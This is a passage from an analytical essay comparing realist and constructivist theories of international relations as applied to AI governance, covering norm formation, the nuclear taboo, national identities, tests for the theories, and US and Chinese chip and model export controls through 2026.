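1. **Emergence.** A few committed people try to persuade governments to accept a new standard. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859, campaigned for armies to treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral, and helped to found what became the Red Cross.
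2. **Cascade.** Once enough states have accepted the norm, others follow quickly. They may want to avoid criticism, or to look like respectable states, and their leaders may want to think well of themselves.
3. **Internalisation.** People take the norm for granted and stop debating it. Few people now discuss whether women should be allowed to vote.

Many norms never get past the first stage. In the cases that Finnemore and Sikkink examined, the cascade rarely began before about a third of all states had accepted the norm. Twenty states had adopted women's suffrage by 1930, after more than eighty years, and about 48 more did so in the next twenty years. The campaign against landmines was much faster. About sixty states supported a ban by May 1997, and 124 had joined the treaty by December.

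Whether a third of states have adopted a norm is a poor guide for advanced AI, because so few states can build it. Finnemore and Sikkink call some states "critical", meaning that the norm can't achieve its purpose without them. Support from France and Britain mattered for the landmine ban because both produced landmines. But the ban could spread without the United States, since many other countries also made or used them. For a limit on training the most powerful AI models, the United States and China are both critical. A hundred other governments could sign up without preventing anyone from training such a model. The usual process may work better for norms that every government can follow, such as having a public body to test AI models.

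Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of a norm in the reasons governments give for breaking it, as well as in their behavior. The United States justified keeping landmines in South Korea, which it would have had little reason to do if nobody had thought them wrong. A norm can therefore exist while a state is violating it, and states can all behave well without a norm, for example because none has yet had a reason to act differently.

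### Nuclear and chemical weapons

The constructivist case most important for AI is the non-use of nuclear weapons, because it concerns a technology that could decide a war. Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999) that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain this restraint. The United States had a nuclear monopoly or an overwhelming advantage for about ten years after 1945, yet it did not use its weapons again, even in Korea. Nor did it use them in Vietnam or against Iraq in 1991. Britain did not use them in the Falklands, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using them. None of these opponents could have retaliated with its own nuclear weapons.

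Tannenwald attributes part of this restraint to a taboo, a shared belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong. She argues that the historical pattern can't be explained without the taboo, though she doesn't claim that the taboo explains everything. She thinks it also shapes how people classify weapons and states. Nuclear weapons became "weapons of mass destruction", a different category from ordinary bombs, and refraining from their use became part of being a civilised country. In this way, a norm can become part of a state's identity.

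Realists reply that a government that did not fear retaliation might still have held back because it had too few bombs, lacked a suitable target, or worried about what other states would do later. Tannenwald acknowledged in a 2005 article that realists could also see the tradition of non-use as reflecting the interests of the nuclear powers. The history counts against that interpretation, since the American government resisted the norm for decades while peace movements promoted it. The other explanations are harder to dismiss, because non-use could have had many causes.

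Some evidence also suggests that the taboo is weaker than its defenders think, at least among the public. *Atomic Aversion*, a survey experiment, found that Americans had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and judged their use largely by how well it would work militarily. This is a problem for Tannenwald, who gives public revulsion an important part in creating the taboo, even though the officials who would order a nuclear strike may have absorbed the norm more thoroughly than the public.

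Chemical weapons are a better case for the constructivists. In *Norms and Deterrence* (1996), Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald consider the usual explanations for why they were not used. Armies have often judged them useful, which counts against the explanation that they have little military value. In the Second World War, gas would have been very effective against Japanese troops in the caves and tunnels of the Pacific islands, but the United States did not use it, even though Japan could not have retaliated in kind. Another explanation is that armed forces weren't prepared for chemical warfare. Price and Tannenwald agree, but argue that legal and moral opposition was one of the main reasons they had not prepared.

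In the Second World War, the prospect of retaliation in kind did not stop governments on both sides from bombing cities with incendiaries and sinking merchant ships. Gas was no more horrible than a firestorm, but Price and Tannenwald think retaliation with gas seemed especially frightening because politicians had already marked gas out as a weapon that nobody should use. If so, the norm helped to make deterrence work, and the two are not rival explanations.

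A comparable norm against AI in general is very unlikely. Governments and armies use AI every day for ordinary tasks such as translation and scheduling repairs, so nobody could treat it as a class of forbidden weapon. A norm against a particular act, such as letting an AI launch nuclear weapons without a human decision, is more likely, especially if the act is easy to recognise. But such a norm might make other military uses of AI seem acceptable, as Tannenwald says the stigma against nuclear weapons may have done for other weapons. A government that had renounced AI control of nuclear launches could present its other military AI as responsible by comparison.

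### Norms that grow out of use

In Finnemore and Sikkink's account, people argue for a norm before states follow it. Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argued in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Changing Norms in International Relations* (2018) that norms can also develop from what armed forces do, without anyone proposing them. They later studied air defence systems, many of which armed forces automated decades ago because missiles arrive too quickly for people to handle every step. An operator may have only seconds to approve or cancel the system's recommended action. Bode and Huelss think long use has made this limited kind of human control seem normal, although states never agreed at any conference that it was enough.

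Their argument matters for the principle that people should stay involved in military AI decisions, which Bessent said Trump and Xi had endorsed. Both governments could sincerely accept it and still disagree about whether pressing a button within three seconds counts as involvement. Official texts may not settle the disagreement. In *AI Technologies and International Relations* (2024), a survey of research, Bode notes that international initiatives on AI have so far mainly produced non-binding guidelines, often with vague principles. Armed forces may therefore decide what human control means through what they buy and how they train operators.

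A realist would say that armies had to automate air defence because missiles are so fast, and that calling the result a norm adds nothing. This is a fair criticism of the air defence case taken alone. The constructivist account would gain support if officials used air defence as a precedent for automating decisions that are not urgent, such as choosing targets days before an attack, because they would then be treating limited human control as proper, not merely unavoidable.

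### American, Chinese and European identities

There is still fairly little work on identity in AI policy. Arsenault found it "striking" that a book on AI and international relations theories left identity and norms out of its discussion of constructivism. The best-known comparison is *Digital Empires* (2023) by the legal scholar Anu Bradford, which describes the American approach to digital technology as market-driven, the Chinese approach as state-driven and the European approach as rights-driven. Bradford is describing how each government regulates, but her categories are close to what constructivists mean by identity because each includes an idea of what a government should do.

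Official American texts describe the country above all as the leader. An executive order of January 2025 made it policy to sustain "America's global AI dominance". The Biden administration put more emphasis on leading a group of democracies. Both administrations assumed that the United States should be first. An offensive realist would expect any state in its position to want the same, so the wish to lead is weak evidence that identity shapes American policy. The choice of partners is better evidence, because it may depend on what sort of country Americans think theirs is and on whose behalf they think it leads.

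China expresses at least two identities in its policy texts. In its 2017 national AI plan, it set the goal of becoming a world centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Tallberg and colleagues cite research that interprets the plan as an effort to use AI to leap ahead and become more competitive. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, however, China presented itself as a defender of developing countries. It called for them to have a greater voice and objected to exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI. Realists will notice that China had a practical reason to object, since the United States had restricted its access to chips the year before. A constructivist would expect China to help poorer countries with AI even where it gained little influence.

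The European Union has the most distinctive identity of the three. In 2002 the political scientist Ian Manners called it a "normative power", meaning that it influences others mainly by defining what counts as normal. The stated purpose of the EU's AI Act is to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI and protect fundamental rights. A realist can point out that the EU has a large market and few leading AI companies, so strict rules cost it less than they would cost the United States. The Act also exempts AI used only for military purposes. This may show that the EU puts security ahead of rights, though its treaties already leave national security to its members. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying some of the Act's main requirements to help European companies, so economic worries sometimes outweigh the EU's identity.

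### Can an identity explain the behaviour that reveals it?

A critic can accept all these descriptions and still find them useless as explanations. If a scholar concludes that the EU values rights because it passed the AI Act, and then explains the AI Act by saying that the EU values rights, the explanation is circular. It also can't be proven wrong, because if the EU had passed no law, the same scholar could have concluded that it saw itself as a free market. The problem is worse when a country has several identities, because one of them will fit almost anything it does.

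Critics often add that constructivism is an approach rather than a predictive theory. Wendt largely concedes this, comparing constructivism to game theory, which can describe conflict and cooperation equally well and predicts neither until someone specifies the players and what they want. He also saw nothing wrong with declining to forecast, since the future depends on what states do with the relationships they have made. In *When "Old" Constructivism Was New* (2024), Finnemore and Wendt recall that the early constructivists often had modest goals. Wendt fairly points out, however, that Waltz's structure alone does not predict which states will be friends either, so realists also have to add something before they can explain a particular policy.

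Constructivists can avoid circular reasoning by first establishing a state's identity from evidence other than the policy they want to explain. Ted Hopf did this in *Social Construction of International Politics* (2002). To find out how people in Moscow understood their country in 1955 and 1999, he read novels, newspapers and school textbooks, most of which had nothing to do with foreign policy. He then asked which states such a country would regard as close or threatening, and compared the answer with what Soviet and Russian leaders did. This was a test because the leaders' actions could have contradicted his answer. Tannenwald takes similar care with norms, defining the nuclear taboo as a belief about non-use rather than as non-use itself.

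Evidence that identity shaped a policy is stronger if it predates the policy. In its National Security Strategy of October 2022, the Biden administration called China the only competitor with both the intent and, increasingly, the power to reshape the international order. But the same administration had issued the first broad American controls on advanced chips for China five days earlier, so it may have been justifying a decision it had already made. Textbooks, films and speeches from before 2022, on subjects other than chips, would be better evidence of whether Americans saw China as an enemy, a rival or a partner.

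Independent texts do not rule out a realist explanation. Americans may have begun to describe China as a threat because it was becoming stronger, in which case power explains both the description and the policy. A scholar can check whether the language changed when China's strength did, and compare how Americans describe other countries whose power has grown. If they describe every rising power with the same alarm, realists are probably right that the alarm comes from the other country's growing power.

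## What each theory predicts, and what would count against it

During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their limits on technology exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called COCOM. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) treats COCOM as a precedent for controls on advanced AI. Western governments disbanded it in 1994, as both theories predict, so its end doesn't help in choosing between them. Russia was by then both much weaker and much friendlier than the Soviet Union had been. A realist can say that Western governments no longer feared its power, and a constructivist can say that they no longer saw it as an enemy.

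When power and attitudes change together, realism and constructivism can predict the same policy. Tannenwald ran into this problem in her work on the nuclear taboo. From the 1960s the United States relied less on nuclear weapons and more on conventional ones. This may have been because the Soviet Union could now retaliate, which made nuclear weapons less useful, or because people increasingly thought using them was wrong. She concedes that both explanations predict the change. AI policy has the same problem, because China became stronger in AI as Americans became more hostile to China.

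Realism and constructivism are also quite loose. Foreign Affairs' *How to Put IR Theory Into Practice* describes them as paradigms, which scholars use to generate theories but which contain no specific propositions themselves. Waltz argued in *International Politics Is Not Foreign Policy* (1996) that his theory could explain why states in similar positions behave similarly, but usually couldn't predict one state's policy. When a critic asked whether it could also serve as a theory of foreign policy, he said it could not.

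Mearsheimer disagreed, arguing in *Reckless States and Realism* that great powers' actions heavily influence what happens in the world, so a theory that can't predict the actions probably can't predict the results. Many other realists also wanted predictions that could fail. Jackson's *Analyticism* says they added leaders' perceptions, domestic politics and much else to Waltz's theory, although Waltz had warned against it. A realist prediction about chip exports needs at least one such addition, an assumption about how much chips contribute to power. A constructivist prediction needs a claim about which identity or norm matters.

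### Four ways to separate the theories

The timing of export controls can help distinguish the two theories. Realists would expect a government to tighten controls soon after a rival's AI improves, even if relations between the two governments are good. Constructivists would expect this to happen after officials begin to see the other country as an enemy, even if its AI is no better than before. Timing can be hard to interpret, though, because governments act on forecasts. A government that expects its rival to catch up in three years may restrict exports now, so a researcher has to find out what officials expected as well as what the rival could do.

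Another test is whether a government treats friendly and unfriendly countries alike when their AI is equally good, as with the imagined French and Iranian models. We can also compare how other countries respond to American power. *Sovereign by necessity?* makes the realist argument that if one state controls a capability the whole world needs, even its friends will build their own, because they can never fully trust its assurances. It would count against this argument if America's closest friends were content to rely on American models while equally capable countries with weaker ties to America spent heavily on alternatives.

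*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of when to release model weights, found that the United States and China both want AI to spread within a preferred group of partners. Waltz would expect this from two states in similar positions, despite their opposed political systems. But the American plan favours allies and the Chinese plan emphasises developing countries, so identity may still affect which partners each government prefers.

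Researchers can also examine the reasons officials give, especially in private, where they have less need to impress others. Tannenwald looked for two kinds of reasoning in American records. If only material interests mattered, officials should have discussed whether nuclear weapons would work, how many they had and whether the war would spread. If a taboo mattered, some should also have said that using the weapons was wrong, or that other people would think so. In November 1950, during the Korean War, a State Department official warned that an atomic attack might achieve the same military results as conventional bombing but would have a vastly different effect on world opinion. He treated the norm as a constraint imposed by other people's beliefs. General Matthew Ridgway, who commanded in Korea, later called most uses of nuclear weapons "the ultimate in immorality", which suggests that he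 held the belief himself.

Tannenwald also asked which side had to justify its position. In 1945 the few officials who doubted that the United States should use the bomb had to make the case against it. Over the following decades the burden shifted to anyone who wanted to use it. American export rules sometimes make this burden explicit by requiring officials to review licence applications with a presumption of approval or of denial. But a presumption of denial could reflect fear of the buyer's power as easily as dislike of its government, so researchers still need to know the officials' reasons. Most of the private records on AI will stay secret for years, so researchers will have to rely on leaks, testimony and memoirs, which often come from people who want to look good.

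The last test is whether states keep to a norm when it puts them at a disadvantage. Rendall and colleagues note that several nations have given assurances about human control of nuclear weapons, but they doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit. Automated launch decisions might appeal to a weaker state that was losing ground, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. On this argument, the side that is falling behind should abandon human control first. If it kept human control even though it believed automation would make it safer, realists would have to explain why.

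Even then, a constructivist could often find another norm to explain the result. In IGCC's *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse*, an interview about research on nuclear restraint, one of the researchers points out that there are many norms and they conflict, so people can choose among them strategically. A government that stops the release of open-weight models can say that its duty to prevent misuse matters more than openness. Constructivists have to say beforehand which norm they expect to prevail, or their theory could explain any result.

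### Evidence a theory must survive, and evidence only it predicts

In *Guide to critical thinking, research, data and theory*, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera judges a prediction by how certain and how unique it is. A prediction is certain if it must come true when the theory is right, and unique if no other known theory makes it.

When a theory makes a definite prediction that other theories also make, the prediction provides what Van Evera calls a hoop test, which the theory must pass to survive. For example, a murder suspect who was out of town that day is innocent, but having been in town does not prove his guilt. Realists must expect a government that believes advanced chips will decide the balance of power to limit how many its strongest rival can buy. If Washington held that belief and still allowed unlimited sales to China, that would be strong evidence against realism.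 Limited sales would be weaker evidence against it, because a defensive realist might favour them to avoid provoking China. If Washington restricted the chips, realism would gain only a little support, since constructivists also expect a government to restrict sales to an enemy.

A prediction that is unique to one theory but not certain to come true gives a smoking-gun test. A suspect found holding a smoking gun just after a shooting is probably guilty, but one without a gun may be guilty too. Suppose secret minutes showed that American officials had rejected a weapon that let AI choose its own targets because they thought it was wrong, even though their advisers expected it to work, expected China to build one and expected nobody to find out. Constructivism would lead us to expect such a document, but realism would not. If historians never found one, that would weaken constructivism only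 slightly, because officials may not discuss a norm they take for granted. Tannenwald allows for this when she says that a taboo can become a shared but unspoken assumption. The danger is that a scholar could then count silence as evidence for the norm.

Some evidence would be decisive either way, like a security camera recording of bank robbers' faces, but Van Evera says such evidence is rare. Most evidence is what he calls a straw in the wind, which slightly favours one explanation. Mahoney, who has studied how to apply these tests to historical cases, adds that hoop and smoking-gun tests also become straws in the wind when there is doubt. For example, the imaginary minutes would be much less convincing if their author had expected historians to read them.

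Van Evera also warns that a correct theory can unfairly fail a test if another factor hides the effect it predicts. The US government might fear China's power but still allow chip sales to China because American companies lobbied for them. Domestic politics can also produce behaviour that looks like a response to power or to a norm.

### The predictions

The table covers four kinds of policy, including the creation of AI safety institutes, which are government-backed bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks.

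| | Realists expect | Constructivists expect | Would count against realism | Would count against constructivism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Export controls** | Controls follow a rival's capability. *Offensive:* the leader tries to keep its rival as far behind as it can. *Defensive:* it restricts only what threatens its security. | Controls follow who counts as an enemy. | A friendly country becomes a serious military competitor in AI, and the leader still sells it everything. | The leader treats friends and enemies alike once their AI is equally good. |
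| **Open-weight releases** | A state allows releases while it lags and stops them near the frontier. *Offensive:* the leader withholds anything useful to a rival. *Defensive:* it may release models that mainly help defenders. | A norm of openness outlasts its usefulness. | A leading state keeps allowing the release of its best models although its rival's army clearly benefits. | A state that has long praised openness drops it on taking the lead and sees no need to explain. |
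| **Safety institutes** | States create them for security and share little with rivals. *Offensive:* even safety methods stay secret if they could strengthen a rival. *Defensive:* states share methods that only prevent accidents. | States create them because responsible states have one, even if they have no advanced models to test. | Rivals share sensitive test results although one side gains much more. | Only states with a practical need create them, and governments close them without embarrassment. |
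| **Diplomatic statements** | Rivals promise what costs them little and break promises that become costly. *Offensive:* they keep racing whatever they sign. *Defensive:* they accept real limits if they can check compliance. | Statements gradually change what governments consider proper. | A state keeps a costly promise although nobody could detect a breach. | Governments break their promises openly, make no excuses and face no criticism. |

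Realists would expect a state that lags in AI to be more willing than the leader to publish its models' weights. The lagging state reveals little by publishing, because its rival already has better models, and free models may win users abroad who would otherwise pay the leader. A state at the frontier has more to lose, since its rival could use the published model to catch up. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that American chip controls can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained.

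Both theories predict that states will copy each other's safety institutes, a process called emulation. Waltz expected states to copy whatever made others successful, while constructivists think states also copy to look respectable. A government that wants to keep up should hire skilled staff and give them powerful models to test. One that cares mostly about appearances may be satisfied with an institute that has the right name but does very little.

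The end of a policy is usually weaker evidence about either theory than its beginning, because governments also give up on policies that don't work. The United States once classified strong encryption as a munition, but had largely dismantled its export restrictions by 2000. *Sovereign by necessity?* attributes this to pressure from industry and to the spread of encryption knowledge through academic papers and open-source software. Washington could have dropped the restrictions while still fearing its rivals' power, or regarding them as enemies, as much as before.

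If the United States kept tightening its controls after its lead was secure, offensive realism would explain this better than defensive realism. But nobody knows how large a lead in AI has to be before it is secure, so a defensive realist could nearly always say that the government was only protecting itself.

### Which predictions came first?

Most of the predictions in the table were made after the events they are supposed to explain. The first broad American chip controls came in October 2022, Britain launched the first AI safety institute in November 2023, and the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with an open-weight model in January 2025. Anyone who already knows that Chinese companies released their model weights while they were behind can easily decide that realism predicts this. Earlier scholarship did little to prevent this problem, since Tallberg and colleagues found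 in 2023 that research on the global governance of AI had mostly described that governance and largely failed to explain it.

Mearsheimer is the main exception. In the 2001 edition of *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, he predicted that the United States would move to contain China if China became a potential hegemon, a state strong enough to dominate its region. Switzer (2020), in *Vindicated John Mearsheimer saw today's bellicose China coming*, recalls that Mearsheimer published an article in 2005 headlined "The rise of China will not be peaceful at all", when most people expected economic growth to make China democratic. The publisher's summary of the 2014 edition says that the United States will "go to great lengths" to stop China from dominating Asia.

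These forecasts deserve some credit because they were unfashionable and came years before the chip controls. But Mearsheimer was predicting containment in general, and an American naval build-up would have fitted his forecasts just as well. The timing is also awkward for him, because he has since criticised American governments for helping China grow after the Cold War instead of trying to slow it down. If he is right, they spent many years doing the opposite of what his theory recommends.

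Other early work is less specific. Sajduk (2019), in *Theoretical Premises of the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on International Relations*, argued in Waltz's terms that AI could change states' capabilities and therefore the balance of power. This is a realist starting point but not yet a prediction about policy. On identity, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a 2022 study by Barnhart, who used the American-Soviet space race to suggest that prestige might also drive the rivalry over AI. If that is right, we would expect governments to fund impressive achievements even when these add little to their strength. Tallberg and colleagues expected in 2023 that the ethical principles many countries had converged on would probably inspire rules around the world. This is closer to a constructivist prediction, but it is too vague to be easily disproved.

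Predictions about future events are less open to hindsight. If a Chinese company took the lead in AI, realists would expect Beijing to stop it from publishing the weights of its best models. Constructivists would expect more hesitation, because China's 2025 action plan called for cross-border open-source communities, and the chair's statement at its World AI Conference in July 2026 endorsed "responsible" international open-source ecosystems. Beijing could cite the word "responsible" to justify stopping publication. For their prediction to count, constructivists should therefore say now whether that would show that the norm of openness had failed or that it still mattered.

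## Export controls on chips and models

Realists and constructivists both expect the United States to keep advanced chips from China, realists because China is its strongest rival and constructivists because many Americans regard China as an enemy. Two exceptions to this pattern are better tests of the theories. Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell China a chip over three times as powerful as the original export limit allowed, and for eighteen days in June 2026 it cut off even its closest allies from two American AI models.

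### How a chip control works

The Commerce Department starts by setting a limit on performance. Its main measure, total processing performance (TPP), is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Exporters need a licence from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security to send a chip above the limit to a controlled destination. Officials presume they will refuse applications for some buyers and judge the rest case by case.

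Many of TSMC's chips never enter the United States. The US Commerce Department controls them through its foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to foreign-made goods if their makers used certain American technology, software or equipment. Every leading chip factory uses American equipment, so the rule covers almost all advanced AI chips.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. For years, this left Chinese companies free to rent chips abroad that they couldn't import. Congressman Michael Lawler said this gap gave China "a real tool to sidestep" export controls, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*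 (2026). His bill to close the gap has passed the House.

### From the first limit to the H200

The US Commerce Department released its first broad chip export controls on 7 October 2022 and formally published them six days later, according to the legal news site JD Supra. They covered chips that both scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as its controlled A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second.

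In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the second condition and limited performance relative to a chip's size, so that companies could not get around the rule by combining many small chips. Its Bureau of Industry and Security said the target was chips "critical for military advantage". In December 2024 the bureau extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. It also claimed authority over more foreign-made goods, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains.

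The Biden administration's last major rule, the AI diffusion framework of 15 January 2025, covered the whole world. Eighteen close partners could buy chips fairly freely. Most other countries faced a national limit of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) through 2027, or about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, although approved data-centre companies could exceed it. China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained shut out. The framework also placed the first controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models.

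Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the framework, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. Companies and allied governments had protested against it, and Commerce said it "would have stifled American innovation", as quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

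The administration also changed its mind about the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay just under the 2023 limits. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that sales to China would need a licence, and the company wrote off $4.5 billion. In July the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from those sales.

In December 2025 Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if the US government received 25 percent. The H200 scores nearly seven times as high as the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score under 21,000, with memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer, faster chips exceeded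 these limits.

The permission came with conditions. A company's shipments of a given chip to China cannot exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers, and cannot delay any American order. The buyer has to screen remote users, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave. The presumption of denial still applied to Chinese-owned companies in other countries, so a Chinese company had a better chance of a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Singapore.

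Exporters soon asked whether the licence requirement for these foreign subsidiaries still applied, because the diffusion framework had moved it to another part of the regulations and Commerce was not enforcing the framework (Holland & Knight, 2026). On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that it still applied. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* dates the requirement to November 2023. Legitimate data centres that were already running did not have to stop.

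### Megaspeed and the rule on overseas data centres

The American government suspects Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed also rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. The Justice Department later took charge of the criminal investigation, and Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers sent on to Malaysia.

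The sums are large but uncertain. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, while The Information, in a headline, put related chip sales to China at over $7 billion. In November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. Treasury Secretary Bessent said publicly that Commerce had been too slow to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed.

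Commerce released the new rule on remote access days later. According to its press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen such a thing before. According to some news reports, the rule took effect immediately, on 16 November. Under the Federal Register text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it took effect on publication, on 19 November.

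The rule closes the rental gap without treating rental as an export. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre's Chinese customers will get "significant" computing power, defined as more than 12 million TPP. That is roughly the power of 760 H200s, whereas the largest AI data centres have hundreds of thousands of chips. Morrison Foerster note that facilities which share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's computing between them. If a data centre takes on a large Chinese customer later, the operator itself needs a licence. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

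Under the rule, officials will review licence applications case by case, without a presumption of denial, and systems that recommend products or videos are exempt. A Chinese shopping site can keep renting chips for its recommendations, but a Chinese laboratory that wants to train a large model will probably need the company renting out the chips to get a licence.

The timing gives realism some support, because Washington tightened the controls while relations were good. Trump said on the day of the rule's release that the United States had "a very good relationship with China right now". But the rule came just after the Megaspeed affair had embarrassed the administration, not after a sudden improvement in Chinese AI. Trump also suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, so good relations may have kept the gap in the controls open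 longer.

### The order on Anthropic's models

The June 2026 order restricted access to two AI models from the American company Anthropic. Mythos 5 is especially good at finding and exploiting software flaws, while Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was available to the public. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

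Officials worried that people could bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method it had seen found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. A White House official called the controls "a last resort" after hours of failed talks, according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

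Commerce often sends private letters telling chip companies that they need a licence to supply particular Chinese buyers, but it had never before used one to stop all foreigners from using an AI model. Mayer Brown also points out that the order treated remote access as an export, contrary to Commerce's earlier advice. The order's legal basis included the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models, but it applied equally to Britain and Japan.

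On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted organisations from the requirement for Mythos 5. All were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the order entirely, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls.

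### China's use of rare earths and its own market

China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and other products. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven of them, and some foreign carmakers soon ran short of magnets.

On 9 October China announced much wider controls. Foreign companies would need Chinese permission to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value, and officials would review sales for use in advanced chips case by case. These controls closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule. China had long condemned American controls that reached into other countries, so it seems to have copied the rule to gain an advantage, as Waltz expected, rather than to appear respectable.

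Three weeks later, Trump and Xi agreed to a truce. China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States suspended for the same period a rule that extended its restrictions to companies majority-owned by blacklisted firms (Bureau of Industry and Security, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2025). China's ability to stop American production lines had won it a concession on export controls. A realist can therefore explain some American leniency as a response to Chinese power, though this explains the suspended rule better than the H200 decision, which came over a month later.

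China has also discouraged its companies from buying the chips that Washington allows. In the summer of 2025 regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged tracking and shut-off functions in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and urged companies to avoid the chip. In September they told the largest technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, according to the Financial Times. Reuters reported in January 2026 that customs officials were turning away the H200, and later that Beijing had approved purchases by a few large companies.

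Beijing apparently lets in enough Nvidia chips to help its leading AI companies while leaving much of the market to Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. A realist would expect this of a state that needs better chips now but doesn't want to depend on its rival for them. A constructivist could say that distrust of America makes dependence on Nvidia seem worse than it is. But Washington had stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 with little warning, so Beijing had good reason to worry.

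### Have the controls slowed China?

The best Chinese models are not far behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that they had been seven months behind on average since 2023. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that in December a Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a longer gap in cybersecurity. These estimates rely on different tests, so they don't prove that China is catching up, but nothing in them suggests that the controls have widened the gap.

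In 2025 Epoch estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked and China about 15 percent. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that year that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while Nvidia sells millions. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective, but he said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

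The Megaspeed figures suggest that a good deal of compute has reached Chinese companies despite the export controls. If a chip costs about $35,000, $7 billion would buy 200,000 of them, as many as Kessler thought Huawei could make in a year. Chinese developers have also written more efficient software, and they can train their models on the answers of American ones. Any of these could explain how Chinese models stayed close to American ones despite the gap in compute.

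The controls have probably made it more expensive for China to train models and harder to run many copies of them, but they have not kept its best models far behind America's. Nobody can measure the effect precisely, because nobody knows what Chinese companies would have built with all the chips they wanted. A realist may think the limit on copies is enough to justify the controls, since an army or an economy needs many copies of a model. But much of officials' language suggests that they wanted a long American lead in the models themselves, which the controls have not achieved.

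### Why sell the H200 to a rival?

Denying chips to China fits relative-gains reasoning well. American companies lose sales, but China loses compute, and a government that worries about its rival's strength may accept that exchange. The H200 rule reverses the exchange. Nvidia earns money and the government takes a quarter of the revenue, while Chinese laboratories get chips that are more useful to them than to their American competitors, who can buy faster ones.

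Even so, the rule's drafters were plainly thinking about relative power. Their stated aim was that China's computing capabilities should "not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". The rule serves this aim by limiting China's purchases to half the volume Americans have bought. A defensive realist can accept such a policy, since it protects the American lead without trying to maximise it. An offensive realist would find it much harder to explain, because the United States could have kept China further behind by continuing to refuse sales.

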